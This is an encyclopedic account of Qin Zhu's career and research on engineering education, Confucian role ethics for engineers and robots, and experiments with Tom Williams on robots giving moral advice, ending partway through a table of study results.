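# Qin Zhu: career and research in engineering education, engineering ethics and robot ethics

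## Education, university posts and present role

Qin Zhu is a Chinese American scholar who studies how culture shapes the ethics of engineers, and how ethical ideas, including Confucian ones, might guide the design of robots and artificial intelligence. He holds doctorates in philosophy of science and technology from Dalian University of Technology in China and in engineering education from Purdue University in Indiana. He worked at the Colorado School of Mines and then at Virginia Tech before moving to the University of Alabama, where he is an associate professor in the School of Library and Information Studies.

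His work spans engineering education, engineering ethics and robot ethics. Engineering education studies how universities teach engineers and how students become professionals. The field is young. Purdue University's School of Engineering Education graduated its first doctoral student in 2006, according to the university's *PhD Alumni Listing*. Dissertations from the school cover topics such as how first-year teams solve problems, how engineers' sense of self changes between school and the workplace, and how to fit professional responsibility into a crowded curriculum.

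That last subject overlaps with engineering ethics, the study and teaching of what engineers owe to clients, employers, colleagues and the public. A typical problem is what an engineer should do when a manager wants to ship a part that failed a safety test. Human-robot interaction, the third field, is the study of how people and robots communicate and work together.

### Dalian and a first stay in Colorado

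Zhu received a bachelor's degree from Dalian in 2005. Virginia Tech's *Qin Zhu, Ph.D* lists the field as materials processing and control engineering, while shorter biographies list it as "materials engineering". In 2008–2009, he was a visiting graduate student in the ethics of technology and engineering at the Colorado School of Mines, according to the school's *Qin Zhu*. He received his first doctorate from Dalian in 2011, in philosophy of science and technology with a specialty in engineering ethics.

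Philosophy of technology already had a history in China by then. Liu, in *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, traces it through five stages over seventy years and says it has been an established discipline for about forty. Chen Changshu, who wrote one of the founding texts (Chen, 1983), wanted philosophers to work on practical problems: how technology relates to nature and society, how the elements of technical development fit together, how people invent and apply technology, and how to judge its value. An article listed among Zhu's works in the online directory PhilPeople treats Chen and a colleague, Yuan Deyu, as two leading influences on a "Northeastern School" in the philosophy of technology.

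Dalian is in the same part of China, and there was probably also a personal link. In 2015 Zhu published a Chinese-language book on the practical effectiveness of engineering ethics, and a related article in the journal *Technology in Society*, with Q. Wang as first author. This is most likely Qian Wang, a philosophy professor at Dalian who, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *Qian Wang*, earned a doctorate at Northeastern University. The interest in what ethics achieves in practice is consistent with Chen's program, but it is only a guess that Zhu got it from there.

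In Colorado, Zhu was at the university of Carl Mitcham, an American philosopher of technology who became a co-author. Mitcham's best-known book is *Thinking through Technology* (1994), an attempt to bring the scattered writing on the subject into one account. Durbin (2006) devoted the first chapter of *Philosophy of Technology* to the book, but called the attempt "premature" in the chapter's title. Mitcham also knew the Chinese field at first hand. The e-book seller Ellibs lists a volume on engineering and philosophy that includes an interview chapter on the discipline's Chinese roots, whose authors include Mitcham and Yuan Deyu.

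Zhu's and Mitcham's work has overlapped many times since. Mitcham co-edited a 2012 volume on peer review and research integrity, which Zhu and another translator translated into Chinese. In 2013 they co-wrote an article on teaching nanotechnology ethics with six others, and in 2021 both co-authored an article on corporate social responsibility and the ethics of engineers' roles. Mitcham (2020), by then at Renmin University in Beijing, wrote *Introduction on the Special Theme “Confucian Philosophy and Technology”* for part of an issue of a philosophy journal published in China, and Zhu had an article in the same issue.

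### Purdue and the second doctorate

Zhu earned his second doctorate from Purdue in 2017, along with a graduate certificate in social policy. The year he enrolled is uncertain, but by 2014 he was publishing on Chinese engineering education policy with the Purdue researcher Brent Jesiek. His dissertation, *Working Effectively with Confucian Engineers*, covered these engineers' political setting and working cultures, and strategies for collaborating with them.

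The degree trained Zhu in the theories and instruments that researchers use to measure what students learn, which philosophy had not done. In an interview with Virginia Tech, he recalled that most of the theories and tools taught in his Purdue classes were "predominantly Western-centric". His scientific objection is that, if research depends on reproducibility and validity, researchers need to check a test of moral reasoning developed in one culture before relying on it in another. His political objection is that researchers impose a tool's Western assumptions without arguing for them when they leave those assumptions unstated, use the tool to grade students or programs in another country, and then recommend improvements based on the grades.

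This recollection dates from years later and may simplify how Zhu's career developed. Zhu's interest in Chinese sources came before Purdue. In 2010, a year before finishing at Dalian, Zhu published an English-language article on Chinese engineering ethics as a dialogue between traditionalism and modernism. Purdue seems to have added the question of validity, which turned a philosopher's interest in other traditions into something one could test with data.

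In the summer of 2016, Zhu attended a four-week National Endowment for the Humanities institute on moral psychology and education, and in January 2017 he attended a winter school on responsible innovation at Arizona State University. Purdue's College of Engineering gave him its award for outstanding graduate student research in 2016.

### Colorado School of Mines

Zhu returned to Mines around 2017 and worked there as a postdoctoral research associate, research assistant professor, and assistant professor of ethics and engineering education. None of the university profiles dates the postdoctoral post. University of Colorado Boulder's *Qin Zhu* lists him as a research assistant professor at Mines and includes his Purdue doctorate, so he held that post in 2017 or later. Purdue's alumni listing gives his title as assistant professor, without a date. He was therefore promoted sometime between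 2017 and his move to Virginia in 2022.

As a research assistant professor, Zhu worked in Ethics Across Campus, a program that coordinates ethics teaching and research across the university and advises any group at Mines whose policies raise ethical questions. Colorado School of Mines' *About Ethics Across Campus* credits the idea to Mitcham and Arthur Sacks, both in the humanities, and Roel Snieder, a geophysicist. A committee took up the work in 2010. Its members came from the technical departments, the administration and the humanities, because the founders wanted ethics to be part of campus life and not only of philosophers' classes.

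Zhu's task was to help manage the Daniels Fund Program in Professional Ethics Education, which paid faculty to build ethics into their own courses. The Daniels Fund, a foundation that supports ethics training at universities in the Rocky Mountain West, had given most of its awards to business schools. Mines was the first university focused on science and engineering to receive one. It got $68,000 for 2016–2018 and $178,000 for 2018–2020.

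The money supported ordinary teaching. Seven faculty members became fellows in August 2016, and six more joined in 2018. Colorado School of Mines' *New cohort of Daniels Fund Faculty Fellows named* reports that each fellow received $5,000 in 2018. Some of the first group also won a second award. Chuan Yue, a computer scientist, had used his first award to turn abstract homework in cryptography and security into small design problems in which students had to make professional decisions. Salman Mohagheghi planned assignments on the social and environmental dilemmas of running a power grid. Hua Wang proposed that a machine learning course cover self-driving cars and automated trading, where machines take on responsibilities that people used to have.

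Colorado School of Mines' *Daniels Fund Program in Professional Ethics Education* describes the fund's aim as "principle-based" ethics and lists eight principles, including integrity, transparency, fairness and the rule of law. By 2020 Zhu was publishing on a different view, Confucian role ethics, a reading of Confucian thought on which people become good by living well in their roles, such as parent, friend or teacher. He could consistently argue for this view while helping to run the program, because the fellows' projects dealt with particular courses and cases. But given the difference between the two views, his Daniels Fund work shouldn't be read as an application of his philosophy.

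Zhu and Sandy Woodson described the program in a 2018 book chapter. They wrote that faculty members were far apart, physically and intellectually, and that a good ethical climate for technical education and research was hard to cultivate. In 2020 Zhu also published two articles with colleagues from this group, one with Snieder on teaching professional ethics through values and one with Woodson on having engineering students write ethics autobiographies.

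As an assistant professor, Zhu was based in the Department of Humanities, Arts and Social Sciences and was also affiliated with the Department of Engineering, Design and Society and the graduate program in robotics. His first article with the Mines roboticist Tom Williams, on robots that object to wrongdoing, came out in 2020. Leonas reported in *Mines faculty to study engineering ethics education across cultures* that Zhu and Rockwell Clancy would lead a five-year study of engineering students in three countries. Zhu also chaired the engineering ethics division of the American Society for Engineering Education.

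A lecture Zhu gave at the Colorado School of Mines in this period combined these interests. In the abstract on the school's calendar, he objected that American thinking about responsible research rested almost entirely on the individual researcher and on models from biomedicine. He wanted to add the cross-cultural setting of research, its politics, the researcher's self-knowledge, and the special problems of disruptive technologies such as gene editing, surveillance and robots. Self-knowledge is an unusual addition because most training in research ethics concerns conduct, such as how to handle data or credit co-authors, with little attention to who the researcher is.

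### Virginia Tech

Zhu joined the Department of Engineering Education at Virginia Tech in fall 2022 as associate professor, a higher rank than he had held at Mines. He was one of seven new faculty members in the department, which taught close to 3,000 first-year students (Virginia Tech, 2022). His teaching there included Foundations of Engineering I, a first-year course. Mines continued to list him on its website as an affiliate researcher.

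When the department asked Zhu what he valued about the university, he named its interdisciplinary research. He was impressed that researchers from different disciplines worked together from the start of a design, with support from administrators at every level. He did not think it counted for much when a civil engineer worked with a computer scientist, or when a project included a social scientist as "window dressing" to show that the engineers cared about social effects. He was new and speaking to his employer's website, so his praise is probably generous, but the distinction matches the way he works, since his robot studies have a philosopher and roboticists as joint authors. He also praised his students, and said that his most creative papers had often come from them or been written with them.

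Jani and Nguyen (2023), in *Oral History*, recorded a 36-minute interview in which Zhu gave a longer account of the same move, discussing the path to Virginia Tech and the obstacles an immigrant from China faces in American academia.

At Virginia Tech he led a research group called LANCSET, the Laboratory and Network for the Cultural Studies of Engineering and Technology. According to *Qin Zhu* on Fifteen Eighty Four, the Cambridge University Press blog, the group aimed to reveal and challenge the cultural values that go unnoticed in engineering training, practice and policy, and to study their effects with experiments and other empirical methods. This research program took up the complaint from Purdue. Zhu was also affiliated with the Department of Science, Technology and Society and the Center for Human-Computer Interaction, and later with a center on the future of workplaces.

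### Books, journals and professional bodies

Of Zhu's books, students are most likely to encounter *Ethics in Engineering*, a McGraw Hill textbook. Zhu is first author of the fifth edition, with Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger. Virginia Tech dates it to 2021 and PhilPeople to 2023. He earlier edited *Philosophy and Engineering* (2017) with Diane Michelfelder and Byron Newberry. The three editors chose not to divide the volume into parts because they saw the philosophy of engineering as still fluid. *Thinking through Science and Technology* (2023), which Zhu edited with Glen Miller and Helena Mateus Jerónimo, echoes the title of Mitcham's 1994 book.

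Lists of his publications can be unreliable. PhilPeople names him as an editor of *Ethics Across the Curriculum* (2018), but Elaine Englehardt and Michael Pritchard edited that volume, and Zhu contributed the chapter on Mines. The same list includes a paper on immune cells in mice and a contribution to a history of Chinese aesthetics, both by other people named Qin Zhu. A 2024 experiment on cooperation among students in Nanjing is probably also by a different Qin Zhu.

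A biography from late in Zhu's time at Virginia Tech, posted on the University of Georgia's events calendar, lists him as an associate editor of *Science and Engineering Ethics* and *Studies in Engineering Education*. He was previously an associate editor of *Engineering Studies*, where he started as editor for book reviews and digital platforms. He has also served on the executive committee of the Society for Ethics Across the Curriculum. He edits the international perspectives section of the Online Ethics Center for Engineering and Science, a website of cases and teaching material, where he started as an associate editor while at Mines.

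Zhu is on the board of directors of the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics (APPE), whose members elect directors to four-year terms. Zhu also co-chairs the association's programming committee with Julia Pedroni, a philosopher at Williams College.

### The move to Alabama

Besides being an associate professor at Alabama, Zhu is Dean's Distinguished Research Fellow in Human-Centered Intelligence and founding director of the Human-Centered Intelligent Systems Initiative, according to the association's list of directors. Both roles are in the College of Communication and Information Sciences. The university's profile confirms the move, but neither source gives its date. The move was probably recent, perhaps in 2026, because PhilPeople lists articles from that year but still places Zhu in Blacksburg, the home of Virginia Tech. It is unclear whether LANCSET moved with him.

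Zhu's move to the University of Alabama matters mainly because he changed departments. At Virginia Tech, his stated interests began with global engineering education and engineering ethics and ended with computing and robotics. The University of Alabama lists human-centered AI first, followed by AI ethics, information ethics, human-robot interaction and AI literacy, and does not list engineering education. His public work now includes AI literacy and ethics programs for learners of all ages, run with schools, libraries and nonprofit groups. Some of this began earlier, since his Virginia Tech biography already mentioned teaching schoolchildren about responsible AI and robots. The new description may exaggerate his turn away from engineers, because Alabama hired him into a school of library and information studies and would naturally stress the interests that suit it.

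## Philosophical work on Confucian ethics, engineers and robots

Zhu's philosophical writing applies Confucian ideas first to engineers and later to robots and AI. Most of it relies on Confucian role ethics, a modern reading of early Confucian texts. These include the *Analects*, which records the conversations of Confucius (551–479 BCE), and the teachings of his follower Mencius (372–289 BCE).

### Confucian role ethics

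Many Western theories of ethics start with an individual and ask which acts are right. Deontology judges an act by rules that bind everyone, and consequentialism judges it by its results. Role ethics starts with relationships. Calling someone a father states a fact but also implies a standard, since there are better and worse ways of being a father. Zhu draws on the philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who hold that a person is the sum of the roles he or she lives with other people. On their view, conduct is moral if it helps those roles and relationships grow. Their reading of Confucius is contested, and other scholars read him as a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist or even a deontologist.

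Early Confucians treated five relationships as models for the rest: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend. Three belong to the family and one to politics, with friendship linking the two. The family comes first because people learn concern for others there and, according to Mencius, can then extend it to fellow citizens and strangers. The concern weakens with distance. Confucians accept this as "care with distinction," meaning that a person owes more to a parent than to a stranger.

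*Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) describes a Confucian account of how people become good through practice. In a repeated cycle, a person observes how others behave, reflects on whether their conduct is fitting, and then tries out what he or she has learned. What counts as fitting depends on *li*, or ritual, which covers daily greetings as well as ceremonies for ancestors. Ritual gives everyone a definite role and so a chance to ask whether they are performing it well. People also show *ren*, or benevolence, the main Confucian virtue, through ritual. They cannot become good alone. A father, for example, learns to be a good father better by dealing with his daughter than by reading books. Everyone starts with the same potential, and people become persons in the full sense through the effort to become good.

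### Engineers

Zhu's early work on engineers was broader than role ethics. In *Engineering ethics studies in China*, Zhu (2010) divided the Chinese field into a modernist side and a traditional side. He traced the modernist side to Marxism and to more technologically advanced countries, and the traditional side to *gong cheng*, the premodern idea of engineering, which Chinese thinkers reinterpreted around 1900. He expected some foreign readers to find this division too simple, but kept it because Chinese scholars commonly used it. He ended by urging those scholars to rethink engineering ethics and so redefine what "made in China" means.

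Zhu later wrote about roles, and a 2018 article extended Confucian ethics from the family to professions such as engineering. His 2021 article with Carl Mitcham and others connected engineers' roles to corporate social responsibility. In *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) distinguish words that only describe what someone did, such as "felon", from role names that also prescribe conduct, such as "engineer". The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires engineers to put public safety, health and welfare first, so an engineer who neglects them can expect blame. The role also limits what engineers may do, for example by requiring them to refuse work outside their competence.

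Confucians differ from some Western role ethicists about where professional duties come from. The philosopher Tim Dare argues that institutions create special duties for professionals, which may permit things that ordinary morality forbids. Confucians see professional life as an extension of family life, and doubt that someone who neglects their parents would be a loyal employee. On this view, engineers can't excuse their conduct by saying that business has its own morality, but loyalty modeled on the family might make it harder for them to report a superior.

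### Why rules fit robots poorly

When Zhu turned to robots, most researchers who wanted machines to act morally were trying to give them rules. Zhu and colleagues objected in 2019 that rule-based theories work badly across the variety of situations a robot meets. They gave little support for this, mainly a passage from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhu made the objection more concrete, arguing that moral rules need a vast number of exceptions and that a robot would have to keep searching and revising them while it worked, which takes time and energy.

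The alternative is to start with the robot's role. A social robot exists for a particular relationship, such as caring for a sick child, so its designers have already imagined a role for it, perhaps without noticing. In the 2019 paper, the authors ask designers to say what the role is, what would make a robot good at it, and what kind of person the user will become by dealing with the robot every day. The last question is the most Confucian, because Confucius thought a good friend makes you better, and the authors think people should judge social robots partly by the same standard.

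They borrow three principles from the philosopher JeeLoo Liu. A robot must first of all fulfill its assigned role. It should avoid causing people the greatest displeasure when it has other options. It must help people improve morally, unless that would break the first two principles, and it must refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in them.

The effect of a design also depends on the user's relationship to the device. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had said that a Confucian could have designed a feature that made Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, respond only to polite requests. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious, because a child may react differently when a father ignores a rude request than when a stranger does, so it matters what Alexa is to the child.

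### Robots that rebuke

*Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) makes the most ambitious use of this idea. It starts from a finding by Williams's laboratory that a robot can weaken people's moral norms just by asking a practical question about a wrongful request. A robot that doesn't mention the wrong therefore seems to condone it, so it needs some way to object.

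Research on persuasion gave mixed answers about how harshly a robot should object. Blunt language works better on people who already think an issue is important, and polite language works better on people who still need convincing. The authors found a reason for bluntness in Confucian friendship, which obliges people to speak up when they see a friend doing wrong. Confucius also distrusted "a clever tongue and fine appearance", although people often imagine that Confucians will do anything to preserve harmony.

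Mencius thought that everyone has a "heart of shame", an innate tendency that can grow into the virtue of righteousness. A rebuke may make people blush or sweat, and on this view these reactions are part of moral learning. After repeated rebukes, people may start to blame themselves before the robot needs to rebuke them. The authors also hoped that rebukes would teach reciprocity, the rule that you should not do to others what you would not want done to you.

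Wang Fuzhi, a seventeenth-century Confucian, taught that a slightly selfish desire recedes if blame follows at once. The authors therefore argued that a robot should object when it hears the request, before anyone has acted, and only if it expects the rebuke to help. To do this, it would need to model people's beliefs and respond to their feelings. The authors conceded that a hint may work better on someone who is already reflective, and that a son's rebuke of his father may not work at all.

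Experiments support the argument's claim that robots influence what people think is permissible. Its claim that rebukes build character over time was a hypothesis, and the authors called for studies to test it.

In *Shifting Perspectives*, a commentary in the same journal, Gunkel (2020) welcomed the focus on relationships. Gunkel and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had argued that a robot's moral status depends on its social relations rather than on inner properties such as consciousness. Critics complained that this gave little guidance on how to treat anyone, and Gunkel thought that Confucian ethics could help provide it. Gunkel also pointed out that the authors had misused "deep learning", a term for neural networks with many layers, to describe long interaction with people, though this mistake does not affect their argument. Gunkel objected more seriously to their suggestion that robots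 might develop "moral knowledge" and carry it from one context to another, which seems to bring back the general principles they wanted to avoid. They do need something of the kind, because a robot must be able to apply some of what it learns from one person to the next if it is to be useful.

Alexis Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, raised a different problem, which is that robots sometimes teach well because they cause less shame. Students whose essays received comments from automated readers rewrote more and resented the criticism less than students who received comments from teachers. Language learners with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on and improved more later, perhaps because they were less afraid of embarrassment. If shame gets in the way of learning, a robot designed to cause it may do harm.

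Elder considered two replies. One was that shame might work differently in moral learning than in a language class, but Elder set this aside as ad hoc. The other was that the students might be defensive because they do not trust their teachers, in which case the relationship is at fault. Elder's own solution was that robots work like cartoons of people, because a simple figure can criticize learners without making them worry about hidden motives. Confucians also think that a mature person feels shame before an imagined ideal observer more than before actual bystanders, and facing a stylized robot might be good practice for that.

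This evidence is indirect, since neither case involved a moral wrong. Elder's solution also suggests a different robot from the one Zhu and his co-authors had in mind. They wanted people and robots to form long, affectionate relationships, but a robot that helps because it is cartoonish could lose that advantage as it becomes more like a friend. Elder suggests experiments that could help settle this, such as comparing rebukes from familiar robots with those from strangers, and varying how realistic the robot looks.

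### How a robot reasons, speaks and acts

In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) drew advice for designers from Confucian philosophy. The "bull" in their subtitle was the language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely words. They called this "fabrication by imitation" and classed it as bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech without regard for the truth. They thought it might be acceptable for a restaurant's customer service, but that in medicine a plausible error could kill someone.

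Their example was GPT-2. Developers now also train models on people's judgments of the models' answers, on written principles and on tasks with checkable results, and the models can work through a problem before they answer. "Blindly spouting" likely text is therefore no longer a good description of the best models. But models still sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so it is still reasonable to demand that a robot's words rest on reasoning someone can verify.

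The paper revises a list by the researchers Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz, who held that a morally competent robot needs four things: a system of norms and the language to discuss them, moral cognition and emotion, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. Williams and colleagues propose that the robot also, or instead, represent the relationships around it, its own roles in them, and which actions are benevolent in each role. It should take those roles into account in its judgments, emotional responses and decisions, and be able to explain itself by referring to them.

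Designers can pursue this through the robot's reasoning, speech or actions. For reasoning, the authors sketch the formula R ∧ C ⇒ A, which means that an action A is suitable given a set of role-holders R and conditions C. For example, if a police officer is on duty and a driver is speeding, the officer can issue a ticket. Each part has a lower and an upper probability because the robot may be uncertain who someone is or what is happening. The authors noticed that "police officer" describes one person but not the relationship, so they proposed pairs of roles. If X teaches a course and Y takes it, the robot infers that X is Y's teacher and Y is X's student.

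This is still a rule, and it can have exceptions. The authors even allow designers to decide what is benevolent by utilitarian calculation or deontological norms. Roles might help a robot find the rules that matter in a situation, but someone still has to write those rules or find a way for the robot to learn them.

How a robot explains its decisions is a separate choice from how it reasons. A robot asked to fetch an unattended wallet could refuse by saying that stealing is wrong, or by saying that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and a good friend would not take it. A robot could reason with rules and explain itself in terms of roles, if that turned out to work best, but its explanations would then misrepresent how it reached its decisions.

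Finally, designers can ask whether the robot's behavior helps people to improve, however it is programmed. The authors argue that JeeLoo Liu's principles could serve as guidelines for designers here, although as code they would be as ambiguous as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

### Ethical pluralism

A robot built on Confucian ideas might make little sense to users in other cultures. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues addressed this concern using ethical pluralism, the view that cultures can interpret a shared idea in different but connected ways. For example, Western liberals value privacy for its own sake, while Confucians have tended to associate it with shameful secrets.

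Western philosophers have also written about roles. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus thought that everyone has a universal role as a rational being, plus local roles such as sibling or citizen, and that people can use reason to work out the duties of each. Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, holds that people can give up most roles if the duties conflict. Confucians rely less on deduction and expect people to discover what a role requires by living it with particular others.

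The authors suggest that designers combine the two approaches. If Tina buys a companion robot, it should arrive with the general duties of a companion and then refine or drop some of them as it learns more about her.

They also admit that roles are not enough. If a patient refuses medicine, a robot caregiver's role gives it reasons both to protect the patient's health and to respect the patient's choice, but does not determine which comes first. The authors conclude that the robot needs more fundamental principles, and that judgments about what is benevolent rest on a community's shared norms. This makes role ethics a supplement to rules, a more modest and more defensible position than the attack on rule-based theories suggests.

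### Can a robot hold a role?

Under the Confucian doctrine of *zhengming*, or the rectification of names, people should live up to their roles and use the names of roles correctly. Calling a machine a friend might violate this doctrine. Elder replies that Confucians think people develop personhood through roles, so excluding robots at the outset would beg the question. Wong goes further, saying that robots could count as persons if they took on ethically relevant roles and duties. Tae Wan Kim, whose proposal appears in Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?*, would give robots role obligations instead of rights. By contrast, Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano argue that a robot made for a purpose lacks the independence that moral agency requires.

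Zhu's own account of roles makes Wong's view hard to accept. In the 2021 paper, a truly caring nurse feels what patients suffer, and emotional investment is one test of whether someone fills a role well. A robot without feelings would fail that test, however well it behaved. The argument for rebukes can still hold, because it only requires that people treat the robot as something like a friend and become better for it. Zhu and colleagues accepted in 2020 that robots might help people reflect on themselves even if the robots can't reflect on themselves. But in that case the duty to object to wrongdoing belongs to the robots' designers.

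Another danger is that a robot takes over a role that a person should keep. Burgess (2021) reports in *Ritualizing Robots* on a talk in which Zhu discussed the film *Robot & Frank*, where a busy son buys a robot to look after his elderly father. Zhu approved of the robot if it did the housework, but not if it took over the son's duties to his father.

### Hierarchy

Confucian roles have often kept women and the young subordinate. The philosopher Kathleen Higgins worries that strong pressure to conform to roles could oppress sexual minorities and anyone else who performs a role in an unusual way. Daniel Bell, who is sympathetic to Confucianism, answers that moral standards from outside the roles must constrain them. Peimin Ni defends Ames and Rosemont differently, arguing that they never meant roles to have fixed content and that people work out what is right in particular relationships. Bell's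 answer is stronger, because people can also work out an oppressive arrangement together.

*The Confucian Matador* partly addressed the problem by replacing the traditional five relationships with five for robots: owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. This removes the patriarchal family, but three of the five pairs are still unequal. The authors recommended role ethics partly because it suits hierarchy and partly because it supports equality and social justice, but did not fully explain how these reasons are compatible. Williams and Zhu (2026; Yifei Zhu, not Qin Zhu) have since acknowledged the "strict patriarchal origins" of Confucian role ethics and proposed a feminist approach to avoid them.

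Qin Zhu discusses the subject most fully in the 2023 article on just hierarchy, which develops a theory by Bell and Pei Wang. They reject hierarchies based on race, sex or noble birth, but think that other hierarchies, including the rule of humans over machines, can serve good purposes. Zhu takes from this theory the ideas that AI systems are tools with a lower moral standing than people, and that designers should judge them by whether they help people fulfill their roles. A machine that frees a daughter from chores so that she can spend time with her parents meets this standard, but a cute robot that her parents come to love more than they love her does not.

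Bell and Wang apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars. If owners could choose how considerate their cars were, polite owners would keep giving way to reckless ones and would eventually stop doing so. Bell and Wang would make deference the default for every car. Zhu adds a harder case, an app that tracks a partner's location, which could equally serve someone who cares about the partner's safety or someone who wants to control them.

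Zhu does not fully accept that AI is only a tool. A robot that works with autistic children may need to seem human to do its job, and it then changes how parents and doctors relate to the child. Parents might monitor treatment less because they assume the robot knows better. Zhu's test is whether a human likeness is essential to the task. It may be essential for the children's robot but not for a vacuum cleaner. In a mine-clearing robot, a human likeness can be dangerous because soldiers might risk their lives to save the robot. The test also limits the case for robots that rebuke people, since a robot's disapproval can shame someone only if the robot seems like more than a tool.

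### Wider views on AI

In the 2023 article, Zhu also describes a disagreement about catastrophic risk without taking a side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom fears that intelligent machines could turn against people, while Bell and Wang reply that AI will cause only ethical dilemmas in the short to medium term. For the long term, Bell and Wang want a strong "pro-human organization" to keep people in charge.

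Zhu also co-wrote a position piece on weaponized AI in 2023 and has given universities advice on guardrails for AI. His work on robots includes a 2026 framework for compassion in social robots. In March 2026 his group sought students for surveys and focus groups on the ethics of compassionate robots in education, according to Virginia Tech's *Undergraduate participants needed for research study on compassionate robots in education* (2026). In the notice, LANCSET stands for the Laboratory for Normative & Cultural Studies of Emerging Technologies, a name that no longer mentions engineering.

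## Experiments with Tom Williams on robots that object to wrongdoing

Tom Williams is a computer scientist at the Colorado School of Mines who runs the MIRRORLab, which studies how robots and people communicate. Williams, Zhu and their colleagues tested whether a robot's moral language can make people behave better, and whether appeals to people's roles or to general rules work better. The US National Science Foundation (award 1909847) and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped fund the work.

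Williams explained the project in a 2020 interview with Rusch, *Improving the human-robot relationship, one successful conversation at a time*. He said that programmers can easily give a robot a list of norms it must never break, but that he wanted to know whether a different ethical theory would better support trust and rapport.

Zhu supplied the ethics and the knowledge of Chinese philosophy. Ruchen Wen, Williams's doctoral student, led the studies on how a robot should word a reminder, and Zhu sat on Wen's doctoral committee, according to Wen's *Curriculum Vitae*. Boyoung Kim, who worked at the US Air Force Academy and later at George Mason University, led the experiments on cheating and donations. Elizabeth Phillips, a psychologist at George Mason, was a co-author throughout, and Ewart de Visser of the Air Force Academy joined some of the work on cheating.

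### From a clarifying question to moral advice

The project and the philosophical case for robots that rebuke people both grew out of a finding by Williams and Blake Jackson, another researcher at Mines. In 2018 and 2019 they reported that people judge an unethical act more permissible after a robot merely asks a clarifying question about a command to do it.

The robot could instead refuse and give a reason. Wen, Kim and colleagues, in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication*, give two answers to someone who wants help with cheating. A norm-based robot says, "I cannot help you cheat because cheating is wrong." A role-based robot refuses "because I am your classmate and a good classmate should not do that." The norm-based answer is explicit about the violation and might provoke an immediate reaction. With the role-based answer, people have to work out what a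 good classmate owes others, and the researchers thought this reflection might do more good in the long run.

These refusals are only illustrations. In the experiments on moral language that Zhu co-authored, the robot gave advice or a reminder, and the researchers measured what people did next. Nobody asked the robot for anything improper, so the results are evidence about whether a robot's moral language changes behavior, but they don't directly test the case for robots that rebuke people.

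### Advice against cheating

In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) gave people a chance to cheat for money. They recruited 240 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analyzed the results of 199. Each participant rolled a virtual die on another website and reported the first number. A one paid 10 cents, and the bonus rose by 20 cents with each number up to 90 cents for a five, but a six paid nothing. The researchers could not see the rolls, so they looked for cheating by comparing the reported numbers with those expected from a fair die.

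Before the roll, NAO, a small humanoid robot, appeared in a video and gave one of three kinds of advice, or none. The rule-based advice was that cheating is "morally wrong behavior". The identity-based advice, which came from virtue ethics, was that cheating "will make you a cheater". The role-based advice was that a good member of the Mechanical Turk community would not cheat at other workers' expense.

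None of the advice worked. A fair die would have given about 17% fives, but the share who reported a five was 35% with no advice, 38% with rule-based advice, 43% with role-based advice and 48% with identity-based advice. No group that received advice differed significantly from the group that received none. Only 12 of the 199 participants reported a six, when about 33 should have rolled one. Kim and colleagues saw preliminary evidence for rule-based advice because it did better than the other two kinds, but this evidence is weak, since people who heard it reported slightly more fives than people who heard no advice.

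However, the comparison group also heard moral language, because the robot told everyone that cheating would leave less money for the next participant. That warning resembles the role-based advice, so the experiment could only measure what the advice added to it.

Kim and colleagues also expected role-based advice to work better on people with a collectivist outlook, but found no significant relationship. People who cared more about competition and status claimed slightly larger bonuses (r = 0.17). The researchers could not tell who had lied, so some of this difference could be luck.

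The team then ran the game with 663 people, recorded each person's actual roll, and had either a robot or a human give the advice. Role-based advice from a human cut the odds of cheating by about 60% compared with no advice, although the estimate was imprecise (odds ratio 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.95). None of the robot's advice had a significant effect. These results suggest that role-based advice can work, but that it is less effective when a robot gives it. They do not prove that difference, because the researchers analyzed the human and robot groups separately, and an effect can be significant in only one group even if the two do not differ.

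Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) reported three studies of the same kinds of advice, though these studies may overlap with the earlier ones. Again the robot did not deter cheating, even when the researchers introduced it as having moral capacity. People who thought the robot had more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. Kim and colleagues attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting your freedom. If they are right, making a robot seem more like a moral authority could backfire. But the finding is a correlation, and cheating might have affected how people judged the robot.

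### Reminders to work carefully

Participants in Wen's experiments had a duller task, counting the words "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book about trades, one on hatters and one on coopers. Between the passages, a NAO robot on video either just thanked them and told them to continue, or also gave a reminder. The norm-based reminder was that they were "obligated to provide high quality data" if they accepted payment. The role-based reminder was that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data."

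The team ran four versions of the experiment with a total of 316 Mechanical Turk workers. The versions differed in when participants filled out a survey about their attitudes to doing paid work well, because the researchers wanted to know whether the survey itself would affect behavior. *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gave a short account, and the full article appeared in 2023 in volume 12 of *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*.

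They reported their results as Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more likely the data are if the robot's message made a difference than if it did not. Values above 3 count as evidence of an effect, values below one third count as evidence against an effect, and anything in between is inconclusive.

| Experiment | Participants | Order of events | Bayes factor for change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
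| 1 | 55 | survey, count, message, survey, count | 0.49 |
| 2 | 48 | survey, count, message, count, survey | 0.30 |
| 3 | 108 | count, message, count, survey | 0.11 |
| 4 | 105 | count, message, survey, count | 15.1 |

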